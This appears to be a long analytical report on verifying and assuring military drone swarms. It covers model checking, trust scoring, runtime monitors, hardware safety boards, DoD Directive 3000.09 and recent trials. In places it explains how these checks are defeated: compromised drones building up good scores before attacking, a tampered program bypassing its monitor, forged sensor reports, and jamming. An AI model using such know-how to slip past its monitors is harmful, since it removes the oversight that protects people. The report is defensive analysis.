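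The group size is a cutoff only if extra robots also never block the rest. This holds if a newcomer can always copy some robot already present, because it will then be ready whenever the whole group has to act together.

For the alpha algorithm, the program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes and checked the three-robot swarm in another 15 seconds. The property fails for three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm too. At least one possible run therefore loses a robot for good, but the result doesn't show that most runs do. Checking each swarm size directly soon became impractical, since five robots had 2.76 × 10³⁴ states and the check of seven ran out of time.

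Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that α was 2, but in their counterexample two robots count as connected when each has only the other in range, which fits α = 1. It is unclear from the paper which version the program checked.

Some swarms have no cutoff. Suppose drones pair off to inspect each other, and the property to be proved is that every drone has a partner. It holds for 2, 4 and 6 drones but fails for 3, 5 and 7, so the result at one size never applies to all larger sizes. A search for a cutoff may then never stop.

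No improved program could remove this problem in general, because a large enough group of simple agents can act as a computer. The number of drones flying high can represent one number and the number flying low another, with the remaining drones in reserve. Moving a drone into or out of the reserve subtracts or adds one, and a group action that is possible only when no drone is flying high tests for zero. Two counters with these operations can run any computer program. A swarm of some size can reach the program's last step if and only if the program eventually stops. A method that could always decide whether swarms of every size avoid that step could therefore decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this.

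Researchers get round this by restricting the problem. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state properties in a language without the word "next", because formulas that use it can count the agents, and they also restrict how agents may interact. For one restricted model, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015) gives a procedure that always reaches a correct answer about whether a property emerges, and applies it to the beta algorithm, a successor to alpha. The choice of restrictions matters a great deal. In *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours* (2009), Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher could reason about any number of robots, but their programs could not easily handle even a few pieces of food.

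### Several types, faults and losses

Most of these methods assume identical agents. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) extends the approach to groups whose agents have different roles, with cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction. A cutoff for a mixed swarm is naturally a list of numbers, one for each type. If all four types in the example had a cutoff of two, a checker would need to examine at most 3⁴ − 1 = 80 compositions, and the results would cover all 1,295 compositions and every larger swarm.

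That would take much less work than flight trials, but each type makes the model bigger, and 80 checks of a detailed model may not be feasible. The reduction in work also comes from the types with many members. A swarm with one or two relays is at or below the cutoff for relays, so the checker still has to examine each of those cases.

The same approach can cover faulty agents. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio add a second type of agent, a copy of the first that can develop faults. One of its internal values may flip, drift or stick, as the heading did in the earlier example. They then check whether a swarm of any size keeps its property as long as the share of faulty agents stays below a limit. A designer can require that the swarm never lose the property, or that it recover the property after losing it.

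The methods above assume that the number of agents, even if unknown, is fixed from the start, so they don't cover losses during a mission. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues study groups that agents can join and leave while the system is running.

### Building a group guarantee from its members

Engineers can avoid part of the state explosion by proving properties of each drone type separately and then checking that the results fit together. Each type has a contract that states the assumptions made about the other types and the behaviour guaranteed if those assumptions hold. If each drone has 200 states, checking three types separately involves 600 states, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for eleven drones together, although checking the contracts against one another takes extra work.

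Suppose a strike drone needs a target's position to within 30 metres. The scouts' contract limits their error to 5 metres, and each relay's contract limits its delay to two seconds. A truck at 40 km/h moves 22 metres in that time, so a report sent through one relay is off by at most 27 metres, which meets the requirement. If the drones spread out and reports have to pass through both relays, the delay can double. The truck then moves 44 metres, and the error can reach 49 metres even though every drone still meets its contract. The proof therefore needs a limit on the number of relays in the path, and somebody has to make sure the swarm stays within it.

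In a 2026 report, Butler and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning for civilian fleets, together with proofs for critical parts and continuous monitoring, instead of exhaustive testing before use. They allow four to six years to develop the reasoning, and five to eight for larger goals such as proofs about neural networks with millions of parameters. They write that the techniques for proving a fleet of AI-controlled drones safe in a thunderstorm "do not yet exist at scale".

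### From the model to the aircraft

A proof about a model applies to a real swarm only as far as the model resembles the swarm. In the alpha model, every robot always hears the others within range, and a single missed reply can break the property that held for two robots. Suppose two robots are driving north side by side and the left one misses a reply. It turns round and drives south while the right one takes another step north, which puts them out of range. The right robot then turns south too, but the left one is already in rejoining mode and drives straight on until it hears another robot. Both head south at the same speed, two squares apart, and never meet again.

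That sequence was calculated by hand from the published rules; Dixon and colleagues do not report it. Their real robots check for neighbours several times per movement, so causing the failure would probably take a short gap in the signal rather than a single lost message. Even so, one interruption is enough to break a property that held on every path of the model. A modeller can add lost messages but has to assume a limit on them, because no swarm can stay connected if the radio may fail for ever. The jammer may exceed that limit. Dixon and colleagues suggest using probabilities for unreliable sensing, which would let a modeller estimate how likely a failure is, rather than only whether it is possible.

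Learned perception is harder to model. A checker might prove that no strike drone attacks until two scouts have confirmed the target. The proof would still hold if both scouts mistook the same tractor for a missile launcher, because the model contains only their reports. Butler and colleagues add that a neural network may satisfy a constraint throughout its training and fail to satisfy it in a new situation. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends proofs that cover any number of agents to agents that are partly learned. But even a complete proof about a network needs a mathematical description of its inputs, and nobody has a precise one that covers every image containing a tractor.

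A software update interrupts a series of test flights, and it also invalidates a proof until someone repeats it. Repeating the proof can be much faster than repeating the flights. For the alpha algorithm, the search for a cutoff and the final check took less than ten minutes, while 300 one-hour flights would take at least 12 days and nights. The engineer also has to update the model, though, because checking the old one would not prove anything about the new software.

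Formal methods have an advantage over statistical testing when there is an adversary. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but an enemy who finds a weakness will use it every time. A model checker examines every move the model allows the enemy, including the worst. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which checks that no group of any size can reach a forbidden state, uses the example of a robot swarm attacking a position defended by a cannon. The defender can also aim an electromagnetic pulse at a location, which stops any robot from moving there. The proof covers those weapons used in any order, but not a weapon that the modeller left out.

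### Whether the proofs are worth the effort

Supporters of formal methods can point out that trials tend to miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one mission in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 flights. If the model contains the fault, a model checker finds it as readily as a common one and prints the steps that lead to it. The checker can also cover swarm compositions that nobody has flown.

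The alpha algorithm provides only partial evidence that model checking finds faults which experiments overlook. The checker found a real flaw, in which a robot depends on a single link to the rest of the swarm, but Nembrini, who devised the algorithm, had already described the flaw in 2005.

Critics can object that the published proofs cover only two or three robots, modelled as points on a tiny grid, and that the results change when the modeller changes the timing. A commander who hears that a swarm is "formally verified" may trust it far more than such a proof justifies. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers but argue that tiny swarms are demanding test cases because each robot has so few neighbours to rely on.

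The critics seem right about clean results but less so about failures. When a checker finds a failure, engineers can replay it in simulation or on real robots and soon discover whether the model was wrong. A clean result gives them nothing to replay, so an error in the model can go unnoticed. Flight trials also rely on a model of sorts, since a test range in good weather stands in for a battlefield.

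Proofs are therefore most convincing for small pieces of logic that a model can match closely, such as the rules for arming a weapon or enabling autonomous mode. In the US Navy's accident of June 2025, one mistaken message removed the lock on a drone boat's autonomous mode while the boat was under tow. A model with a few dozen states could probably have exposed this danger if it had included the towline. Engineers can also prove properties of a simpler mechanism that blocks unsafe actions in flight, which is the idea behind runtime assurance.

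## Checking the swarm's members during a mission

Proofs and trials apply to the swarm as it was before take-off. During a mission, an ally's drone may replace one that the enemy shot down, a working drone may develop a fault, and the enemy may capture a drone and send it back. A swarm can check each member when it joins, while it works, and just before it acts. The relay in the earlier example, which reports its position 200 metres too far east, is a good test of what these checks can catch.

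### Proving identity on arrival

If a scout from an allied country arrives to replace a lost one and the other drones have never communicated with it, they need to check that it isn't an enemy drone. In *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, Lassfolk and Kari propose using certificates, which are digital statements from an authority vouching for a device.

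At the depot, each drone receives a secret key, a certificate from its own authority, and a list of the allied authorities it should accept. In flight, it attaches the certificate, the time and a digital signature to every message. A drone that receives the message checks that the authority is on its list, that the message is recent, that the certificate is valid, and that the signature matches the message. Because these checks only require listening, a valuable drone can find a cheap friendly relay without giving away its position by transmitting. Conventional handshakes require several messages in both directions.

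The certificates use radio capacity. Lassfolk and Kari cite an earlier estimate that certificates add 13% to 27% to messages carrying 500 to 1,000 bytes of data. This is consistent with a fixed addition of about 130 bytes, which would more than triple the size of a 50-byte heading report. Lassfolk and Kari would reduce the addition by sending a short name for the authority instead of its full key.

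A message that passes the checks comes from a device with the right secret key, and nobody has altered it on the way. The misplaced relay's report would pass because it is genuine, even though it is wrong. So would messages from a captured drone if the enemy could still use its key. Lassfolk and Kari acknowledge this problem and suggest short-lived certificates or a blacklist. If certificates lasted 12 hours, the swarm would keep accepting a drone captured at a random moment for six hours on average, and longer missions would need to renew certificates by radio. A blacklist could work faster, but Lassfolk and Kari leave open who would have the authority to exclude another country's drone and how to tell the rest of the swarm securely. They describe their procedure in pseudocode and do not test it on drones.

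A certificate can also describe the drone's properties. It would be useful to include software versions, since operators need them to decide which other drones to distrust after one makes an error. But the enemy could read them too, and Lassfolk and Kari warn that this field might leak information.

### Scoring members by their conduct

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* that a single identity check is not enough, because a compromised drone can behave normally at first and attack later. In their design, a swarm manager mixes real tasks with small tests, such as flying quickly to a given place. It records how late each drone arrives and how far from the target, and uses these results to update the probability that the drone is working for the enemy. It then accepts or rejects the drone, or requests assessments from the drone's neighbours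 if the result is unclear.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a drone is bad, meaning faulty or compromised, after each test. Suppose 5% of drones are bad. A sound drone arrives late in 10% of tests and a bad one in 60%. One late arrival multiplies the odds that a drone is bad by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which raises the probability from 5% to 24%. A second late arrival raises it to 65% and a third to 92%. Each on-time arrival multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

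This calculation treats the results as independent. A strong headwind could make every reliable drone late three times in a row, and the manager would then suspect the whole swarm.

A drone can also build up a good score before it does any harm. After ten punctual arrivals, the calculated probability that it is bad is below 0.002%. It would then take seven late arrivals in a row to raise that probability above one half. If the manager counted only the last five tests, three late arrivals would be enough. Wang and colleagues similarly let credit for good conduct fade over time and add a penalty for betrayal. But giving older tests little or no weight may clear a relay that fails only occasionally, and a heavy penalty may exclude a sound drone after one gust of wind. No score can prevent harm from a drone that first misbehaves at the decisive moment.

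*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate how trustworthy each drone and its data are, and gives more weight to data from reliable sources. Such a model can represent a drone that becomes compromised during the mission, which the simple update above cannot. The model's estimates still depend on what the other drones can observe.

Pooling scores from several neighbours reduces the effect of one drone's poor view, but exposes the result to false ratings. Suppose four neighbours rate a drone from 0 to 1, and the swarm excludes any drone with an average below 0.7. Three honest neighbours give it 0.9 and a compromised one gives it 0. The average is 0.675, so a single false rating removes a sound drone. The median would still be 0.9, but it would fall to 0.45 if two of the four neighbours were compromised and gave 0.

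Mixed swarms make it harder to define normal behaviour. A fixed-wing relay turns more slowly than a quadcopter and would do badly on a test of quick manoeuvring. The manager therefore needs separate expectations for each type, and if a type has only one member, the manager has nothing to compare it with. Like W-MSR, comparing members' reports can also count against an honest specialist.

Some checks use physical measurements instead of the members' opinions. To detect false satellite positions, Wang and colleagues have drones measure their distances to one another and compare these with the distances implied by their reported positions. This could expose the misplaced relay. If a scout that has its own position right is 600 metres due west of the relay, the reported positions put them 800 metres apart. If the scout is 600 metres due south, the reported positions put them 632 metres apart,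 so the error is much harder to detect. A scout that calculates its position from that relay may share the error and find no mismatch.

### SHIELD's measure of uncertainty

Most systems have separate rules for scoring members, detecting intrusions and calling the operator. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, base all three partly on one quantity, called vacuity, which measures how little evidence supports a judgement. In its standard form it is

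u = K / (K + E)

Here K is the number of possible answers and E is the total evidence for all of them. If the question is whether a vehicle is present, K is 2. With no evidence, u is 1, and with 18 units of evidence it is 0.1.

In SHIELD, vacuity affects how much weight members give one another, whether the software suspects an attack, and whether it asks the operator for a yes-or-no decision. The software can quarantine a suspect drone and try to recover it without the operator. Wasif and colleagues justify this autonomy partly by claiming that people cannot effectively supervise more than a dozen drones, but the OFFSET exercise calls that claim into question.

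Low vacuity doesn't guarantee a good judgement. Eighteen units of evidence for a vehicle give the same vacuity, 0.1, as nine units for and nine against, although in the second case the judgement is equally likely to be right or wrong. A successful deception may also supply plenty of evidence for the wrong answer. SHIELD partly addresses this by checking whether members behave consistently.

Wasif and colleagues simulated swarms of 8 to 32 drones that watched a series of waypoints under six classes of attack: false satellite positions, jamming, Byzantine manipulation, replayed messages, malicious software and network intrusion. SHIELD improved mission success by up to 60% and reduced human interventions by 53% compared with the baselines. It detected more than 80% of compromised drones, with fewer than 15% false positives. The 60% is a best case and a relative improvement, so it could mean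 a rise from 50% to 80% or from 10% to 16%, depending on the baseline's success rate.

If 4 of 32 drones are compromised, a detector that performs exactly at those limits finds about three of them and wrongly flags about four of the 28 sound ones, so more than half of the quarantined drones would be sound. A swarm of identical scouts might manage without them, but in a mixed swarm a false alarm could remove the only relay.

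### Charging robots for bad reports

A swarm can also limit a faulty member's influence by making members spend tokens to submit reports. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this on small wheeled robots. The tokens came from a program on a blockchain, a shared record that every member stores and no single member can rewrite. The program gave each robot some tokens, then rewarded reports close to the group's current estimate and gave nothing for outliers. A robot that kept sending bad reports therefore ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the estimate.

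The robots had to estimate what share of a chequered floor was white, which was 25%. The faulty robots always reported 0%. In trials with 24 physical robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points when none were faulty and stayed below 2.2 points when nine (37.5%) were. A plain average of 15 correct reports and nine zeros would be wrong by 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer as the number of faulty robots rose. Strobel and colleagues also simulated up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty.

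The method adds radio traffic because every robot keeps a copy of the record, so each report has to reach all the others. If every robot sends one report, that takes 552 deliveries in a swarm of 24 and 14,280 in a swarm of 120, not counting the messages the robots exchange to agree on the record. Strobel and colleagues have published traffic logs for each robot, which a designer could use to check how traffic grows in practice. Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, reports that the extra load on processors, memory and disk space was manageable. Radio capacity may be the tighter limit for drones that face jamming.

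The 2023 experiments used swarms with fixed membership. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that the filter can fail when robots may join during the task. In one simulation, four of the initial eight robots were faulty and pulled the shared estimate so far towards zero that the filter rejected honest newcomers as outliers. The acceptance rule was also public, so a dishonest robot could keep its reports just inside the limit and shift the estimate gradually.

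Zakir and colleagues therefore let each robot apply a private test and submit a list of suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can contribute reports immediately but can't vote until they complete a probation. In simulation, when probation required ten valid reports instead of one, the swarm wrongly removed fewer honest robots and found about as many faulty ones or more. But in an experiment that began with some faulty robots already in the swarm, they still made up about a third of it when their faults were subtle.

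Honest robots were at risk partly because the white tiles were clustered, so a robot's measurements depended on where it had been. This happened even though the robots and their sensors were identical. In a mixed swarm, the token program might stop paying the only drone whose thermal camera had found the vehicle.

### Blocking an unsafe action

A drone can pass all these checks and still be about to fly into a building, so runtime assurance adds a final check on what it does. A complex program, such as a learned planner, proposes a command. A small monitor compares the drone's measured state with fixed limits and lets the command through if the drone is within them. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over, for example by braking and holding position. Once the drone is safely within its limits again, the planner can resume control. The argument for safety depends on the monitor and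 backup, which engineers can test and prove correct much more easily than the planner.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an earlier design called the Simplex architecture. Later versions include SOTER, a framework for programming robots, and ASTM F3269, a standard for drones. The limits have to allow for the time a drone needs to stop. In the paper's simulations, quadcopters flying at 5 metres per second travelled about 4 metres after a veto, so the monitor intervened 10 metres from an obstacle and released control at 12. The gap keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

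Runtime assurance establishes only that the drone stays within its stated limits. A strike drone that uses the misplaced relay's data can fly safely, at a permitted height and speed, to an empty field. A rule against leaving the search area might not help, because the monitor may get the drone's position from the same relay.

### Guarded Swarms

If the monitor is software on the same computer as the planner, an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to switch the monitor off. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes an architecture called Guarded Swarms, in which analogue circuits between each vehicle's controller and its motors make the final check on commands. Separate circuits limit thrust, tilt, distance to obstacles, electrical current and temperature, and there is a physical emergency stop. Any one of these can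 block or reduce a command on its own.

Software still decides on missions. In a coastal defence example, radar and a radio detector must both indicate a possible hostile drone within three seconds. A camera must then confirm it, and a person must authorise the response. Each order includes a record of the observations that led to it and the supervisor who approved it.

Borghoff and colleagues tested the architecture with two simulated quadcopters and a ground vehicle. The vehicles ran real autopilot software, but the safety board was another program on the same computer. In 60 runs with conflicting evidence, late evidence or a refused authorisation, the software never launched a mission. They then simulated attacks on the system, with ten runs for each set-up:

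| What went wrong | What happened |
|---|---|
| Someone forged a mission order | The drone set off towards a building, and the safety board stopped it in every run |
| A tampered control program ignored the safety board | The drone hit a building in every run |
| The same program, with a separate gate enforcing the board's decision | The drone stopped about 5.9 metres away in every run |
| Someone forged the sensor reports | The software confirmed a non-existent threat in every run, and launched a mission whenever the supervisor approved |

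The difference between the second and third rows is the best evidence for the design. The same monitor prevented every collision when a separate gate enforced its decisions, and none when the program it was supposed to restrain enforced them. But ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

Other problems came from the swarm's coordination and the monitor's own data. In an early version, the software sent both quadcopters after the same target and they collided, although their safety boards were active. Each had a single distance sensor, which faced forward, so neither detected the other. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the rule for assigning targets and concluded that a real board needs sensors facing in every direction. They also found that a faulty clock could ground a healthy drone or make old sensor readings look current.

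So far, they have built the software and the simulation. Their most important next step is a physical safety board, because only separate hardware can show whether the protection survives an attack on the whole computer. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) also proposes moving some of the coordination rules onto a programmable chip, but offers no complete prototype or performance measurements.

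### Records and radio failures

The checks also differ in the evidence they leave for a commander after the mission, and in how they behave when members lose contact.

| Check | What a commander could examine | If communication fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Who signed each message, and whether anyone altered it | Neighbours can still identify one another, but new blacklist entries don't arrive |
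| Scores between members | How each score changed, if the drones save their observations | Scores become outdated |
| SHIELD | Quarantines, recoveries and calls to the operator, if the software logs them | Ambiguous cases can't reach the operator |
| Token economy | A shared record of reports and rewards | The record stops growing if no group contains a majority |
| Guarded Swarms | The observations and approval behind each order | The safety board keeps working, but new approvals don't arrive |

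Suppose a commander wants to know why a strike drone flew to an empty field. Signed messages would identify the relay that sent the wrong position. Scores might show that other drones had rated it unreliable, and the record described in Guarded Swarms would link the order to a scout's report and to the person who approved it. The commander would still need an independent measurement, perhaps from the second relay, because none of these records would show that the position was wrong.

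Secrecy can make later checks harder. Zakir and colleagues keep each robot's test private so that dishonest robots can't exploit it, but a commander who saw only the votes wouldn't know why the swarm had expelled a drone. An analogue circuit likewise leaves no record of a blocked command unless another device logs it. A sound design would therefore record the reasons for each decision where other members can't read them during the mission.

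Communication failures affect the shared record most directly. The method Strobel and colleagues used to maintain it needs a majority of the robots to confirm new entries. If a ridge split 24 robots into two groups of 12, neither group could confirm any. With groups of 15 and 9, the larger could continue, and the smaller would have to catch up later. *TRIBES*, a simulated framework that combines a blockchain with fault detection, reduced the longest delay in reaching agreement by about a third compared with decentralised baselines, but faster agreement doesn't help a group that lacks a majority.

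The safety board in Guarded Swarms can work without radio, but one of the proposed circuits lands or disables the vehicle if it stops receiving a continuous guard tone. A jammer that blocked the tone could therefore bring down every vehicle with that circuit.

Approvals also have to arrive in time. In the coastal simulation, evidence of a threat remained valid for about 18 seconds. Approvals delayed by 10 seconds launched a mission in every run, while those delayed by 20 seconds never did. A slow link would leave a person less time to examine the evidence.

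### Scores between machines and the operator's trust

Researchers often call the scores that members give one another "trust". Software uses these scores to weight or exclude a member, whereas the operator's trust is an attitude. A swarm could score its members accurately while the operator trusts the swarm far too much or too little.

Pang and Liu's Trust-R simulation provides the closest evidence on whether drones' assessments of one another affect how well people calibrate their trust in the swarm. Viewers trusted the swarm more when it limited a failed drone's influence. But Pang and Liu didn't establish how much trust the swarm deserved, and they took their weights from people's ratings, not from the drones' assessments of one another. The token economy experiment had no operator and the Guarded Swarms experiment used a scripted supervisor, so neither answers the question.

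Better checks between machines could make the operator's trust less accurate. Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 judgements. It handles 900 itself and gets 98% of them right. It refers the other 100 to the operator, and its own best guess is right in only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, but an operator who saw only the referred cases would see it get 40% wrong. SHIELD's calls to the operator could have this effect because they select the hardest cases for the swarm. Showing the operator a sample of routine cases would help correct the operator's trust, but would add back some of the saved workload.

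The operator also has to judge the detector. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining suspected attacks on drones, a conversation with a language model and a dashboard with raw telemetry and packet logs. The study's measures of reliance are consistent with the concern that people accept a plausible diagnosis without checking the data enough. The paper suggests making quick agreement harder when the model's confidence is low, for example by requiring the operator to match the diagnosis to a trend in the data before approving a countermeasure. If more than half of the quarantined drones might be sound, as in the example of 32, a fluent explanation of each quarantine could do real harm.

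In a direct test, two groups of operators would command the same swarm, but only one group would see the members' scores. Some drones would have faults that lower their scores, and others would have faults that don't, such as the relay's wrong position. Researchers would compare how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted. If the scores improved calibration, the operators who saw them would reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. They also would not accept a report merely because the drone that sent it had a high score.

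## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field a swarm

Before a swarm carries live munitions, somebody has to decide whether the trials, proofs and operator tests are good enough. The main American rules for that decision are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the one to use. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how a rapid update would prevent friendly fire and enemy manipulation if it compressed testing.

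### Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks, but all exempt systems must still be tested. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the previous version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 text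 did not change that.

The swarm of five scouts, four strike drones and two relays is probably semi-autonomous, because a strike drone attacks only after the operator approves the target. It could therefore reach combat units without the senior review. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a scout or relay considered alone, although an error by either can send a strike drone to an empty field. If the whole swarm counts as the weapon system, the directive covers all eleven drones. The directive does not mention swarms or define their boundaries. The safer reading includes everything that a strike drone's aim depends on.

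The classification also depends on how the operator behaves. If an operator approves every recommendation unread, the swarm is choosing the targets, even if it is officially classified as semi-autonomous. Records of how often operators reject wrong recommendations therefore help show whether the swarm is semi-autonomous in practice.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also ambiguous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for them one by one, or how to assign responsibility if they then attack unlawfully.

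### Applying the rules when the composition changes

The directive requires tests to be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The last requirement suits swarms because testing each drone alone would not meet it. But the tests only have to give "sufficient confidence", which the directive does not quantify. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, two officials could look at 300 missions without a failure and disagree about whether they were enough.

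The rules on retesting are harder to apply. After the first operational tests, any change needs further testing to show that critical safety features still work. The testers must identify new "operating states", and the Pentagon's test director can order extra tests for each one. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For a single drone, the states might be searching, attacking and returning.

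A swarm's composition also fits the definition, since the eleven drones can be written as the vector (5, 4, 2). Losses alone could produce 88 other compositions (6 × 5 × 3 = 90, less the empty swarm and the original). If every composition is a state, the test director could order 88 more sets of tests before anyone has updated the software or added a replacement. If composition doesn't count, even losing the last relay requires no test. Grouping compositions by whether they have none, one or several of each type would leave 25 new states.

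A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different. A change in the swarm's composition isn't on that list, so an approved swarm could lose both relays without triggering a review, and adding an ally's scout would trigger one only if, say, its algorithms were different enough. Before fielding, the reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but each correction produces software that the earlier tests didn't cover.

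Pressure to move faster could limit repeat safety reviews. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover attack swarms, but if a similar rule did, someone would have to decide whether a swarm that has lost a relay is still the same system.

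Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display of the swarm's average battery charge would count as feedback on status, even if it hid the fact that two relay drones were nearly out of power. The procedures also need to work on part of a swarm, such as a single model of drone. During DARPA's OFFSET exercise, one model of quadcopter fell in the wind. An assessor could test this by timing operators as they recall one type of drone.

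The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the standard deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. It is easier to test the related rule that a weapon must stop or request the operator's input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. A swarm that has lost its last relay can't reach the operator, so it must stop. A tester can check this by switching off the relay during a mock attack.

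KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. A swarm needs such monitoring more than most systems because its members keep changing, though the projects in the survey were not specifically swarms.

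Congress may make the rules stricter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft would put the review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to be working by 1 October 2027.

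### JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, covers AI in general and applies across the armed forces. The summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy also gives guidance on safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

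Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a law firm's guide, adds that the British policy covers robotic and autonomous systems. An unarmed scout that uses AI to recognise vehicles should therefore fall within that policy, though on its own it falls outside the American directive. The British policy's broader scope is an advantage for a mixed swarm.

*Principles into Practice*, a training tool, says that personnel who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced, so that they understand how a system behaves and where its limits are. A swarm operator's qualification has to state which compositions they have handled, because somebody trained only with two working relays may not know what the other drones do when a relay fails.

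UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the principles. Producing evidence that a particular system meets them is still difficult, and *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical problems.

### What recent trials show

A demonstration shows that a swarm can do something at least once. A measurement records how often it succeeds and fails, and an independent check is done by someone with no stake in the result. Most public evidence about military swarms consists of demonstrations.

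The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, gave the British Army an experimental swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it. BlueBear, a Saab company, and a group of companies led by Applied Intuition supplied competing versions. The Army judged how well each version completed representative battlefield tasks in realistic conditions, and it plans more trials for 2026 and 2027.

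Estimating reliability from the eight weeks of flying requires the number of missions and the number of failures, and Dstl's announcement gives neither. If the Army had flown five missions a day, five days a week, it would have flown 200. If none of them had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.5%. The announcement also describes the project as building on joint work under AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, but includes no results from that work.

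The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme brings companies and trained troops together at events called Crucibles. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions to demonstrate their systems or observe at the June 2026 event in Florida.

One of them was Auterion, which makes drone software. Citing a Bloomberg report, the Russian-language outlet RTVI describes a separate company demonstration on a farm in Maryland. An operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five quadcopters a different part of it. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew to the tank by themselves and hit its side one after another. In an earlier trial in Florida, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in a coordinated attack.

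These demonstrations show that a small group can coordinate an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but they provide very little evidence of how reliably it can do so. Five hits out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, and three out of three with a rate of up to 63%. These limits assume independent attempts, but the five drones attacked the same tank on the same day with the same company's software.

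Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones using its software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with automatic target recognition. That figure isn't enough to show how reliable a swarm is. It comes from the maker, and RTVI's account includes no independent check. The number of attempted strikes is also missing, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 92% if the drones attempted 6,500 strikes, but 30% if they attempted 20,000. It is also unclear how many of the drones worked as a swarm or how many hit the wrong target.

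| Case | Demonstrated | Numbers made public | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| British test bed | Eight aircraft under collective control doing battlefield tasks | Aircraft and weeks | None reported; the Army judged the systems as a customer |
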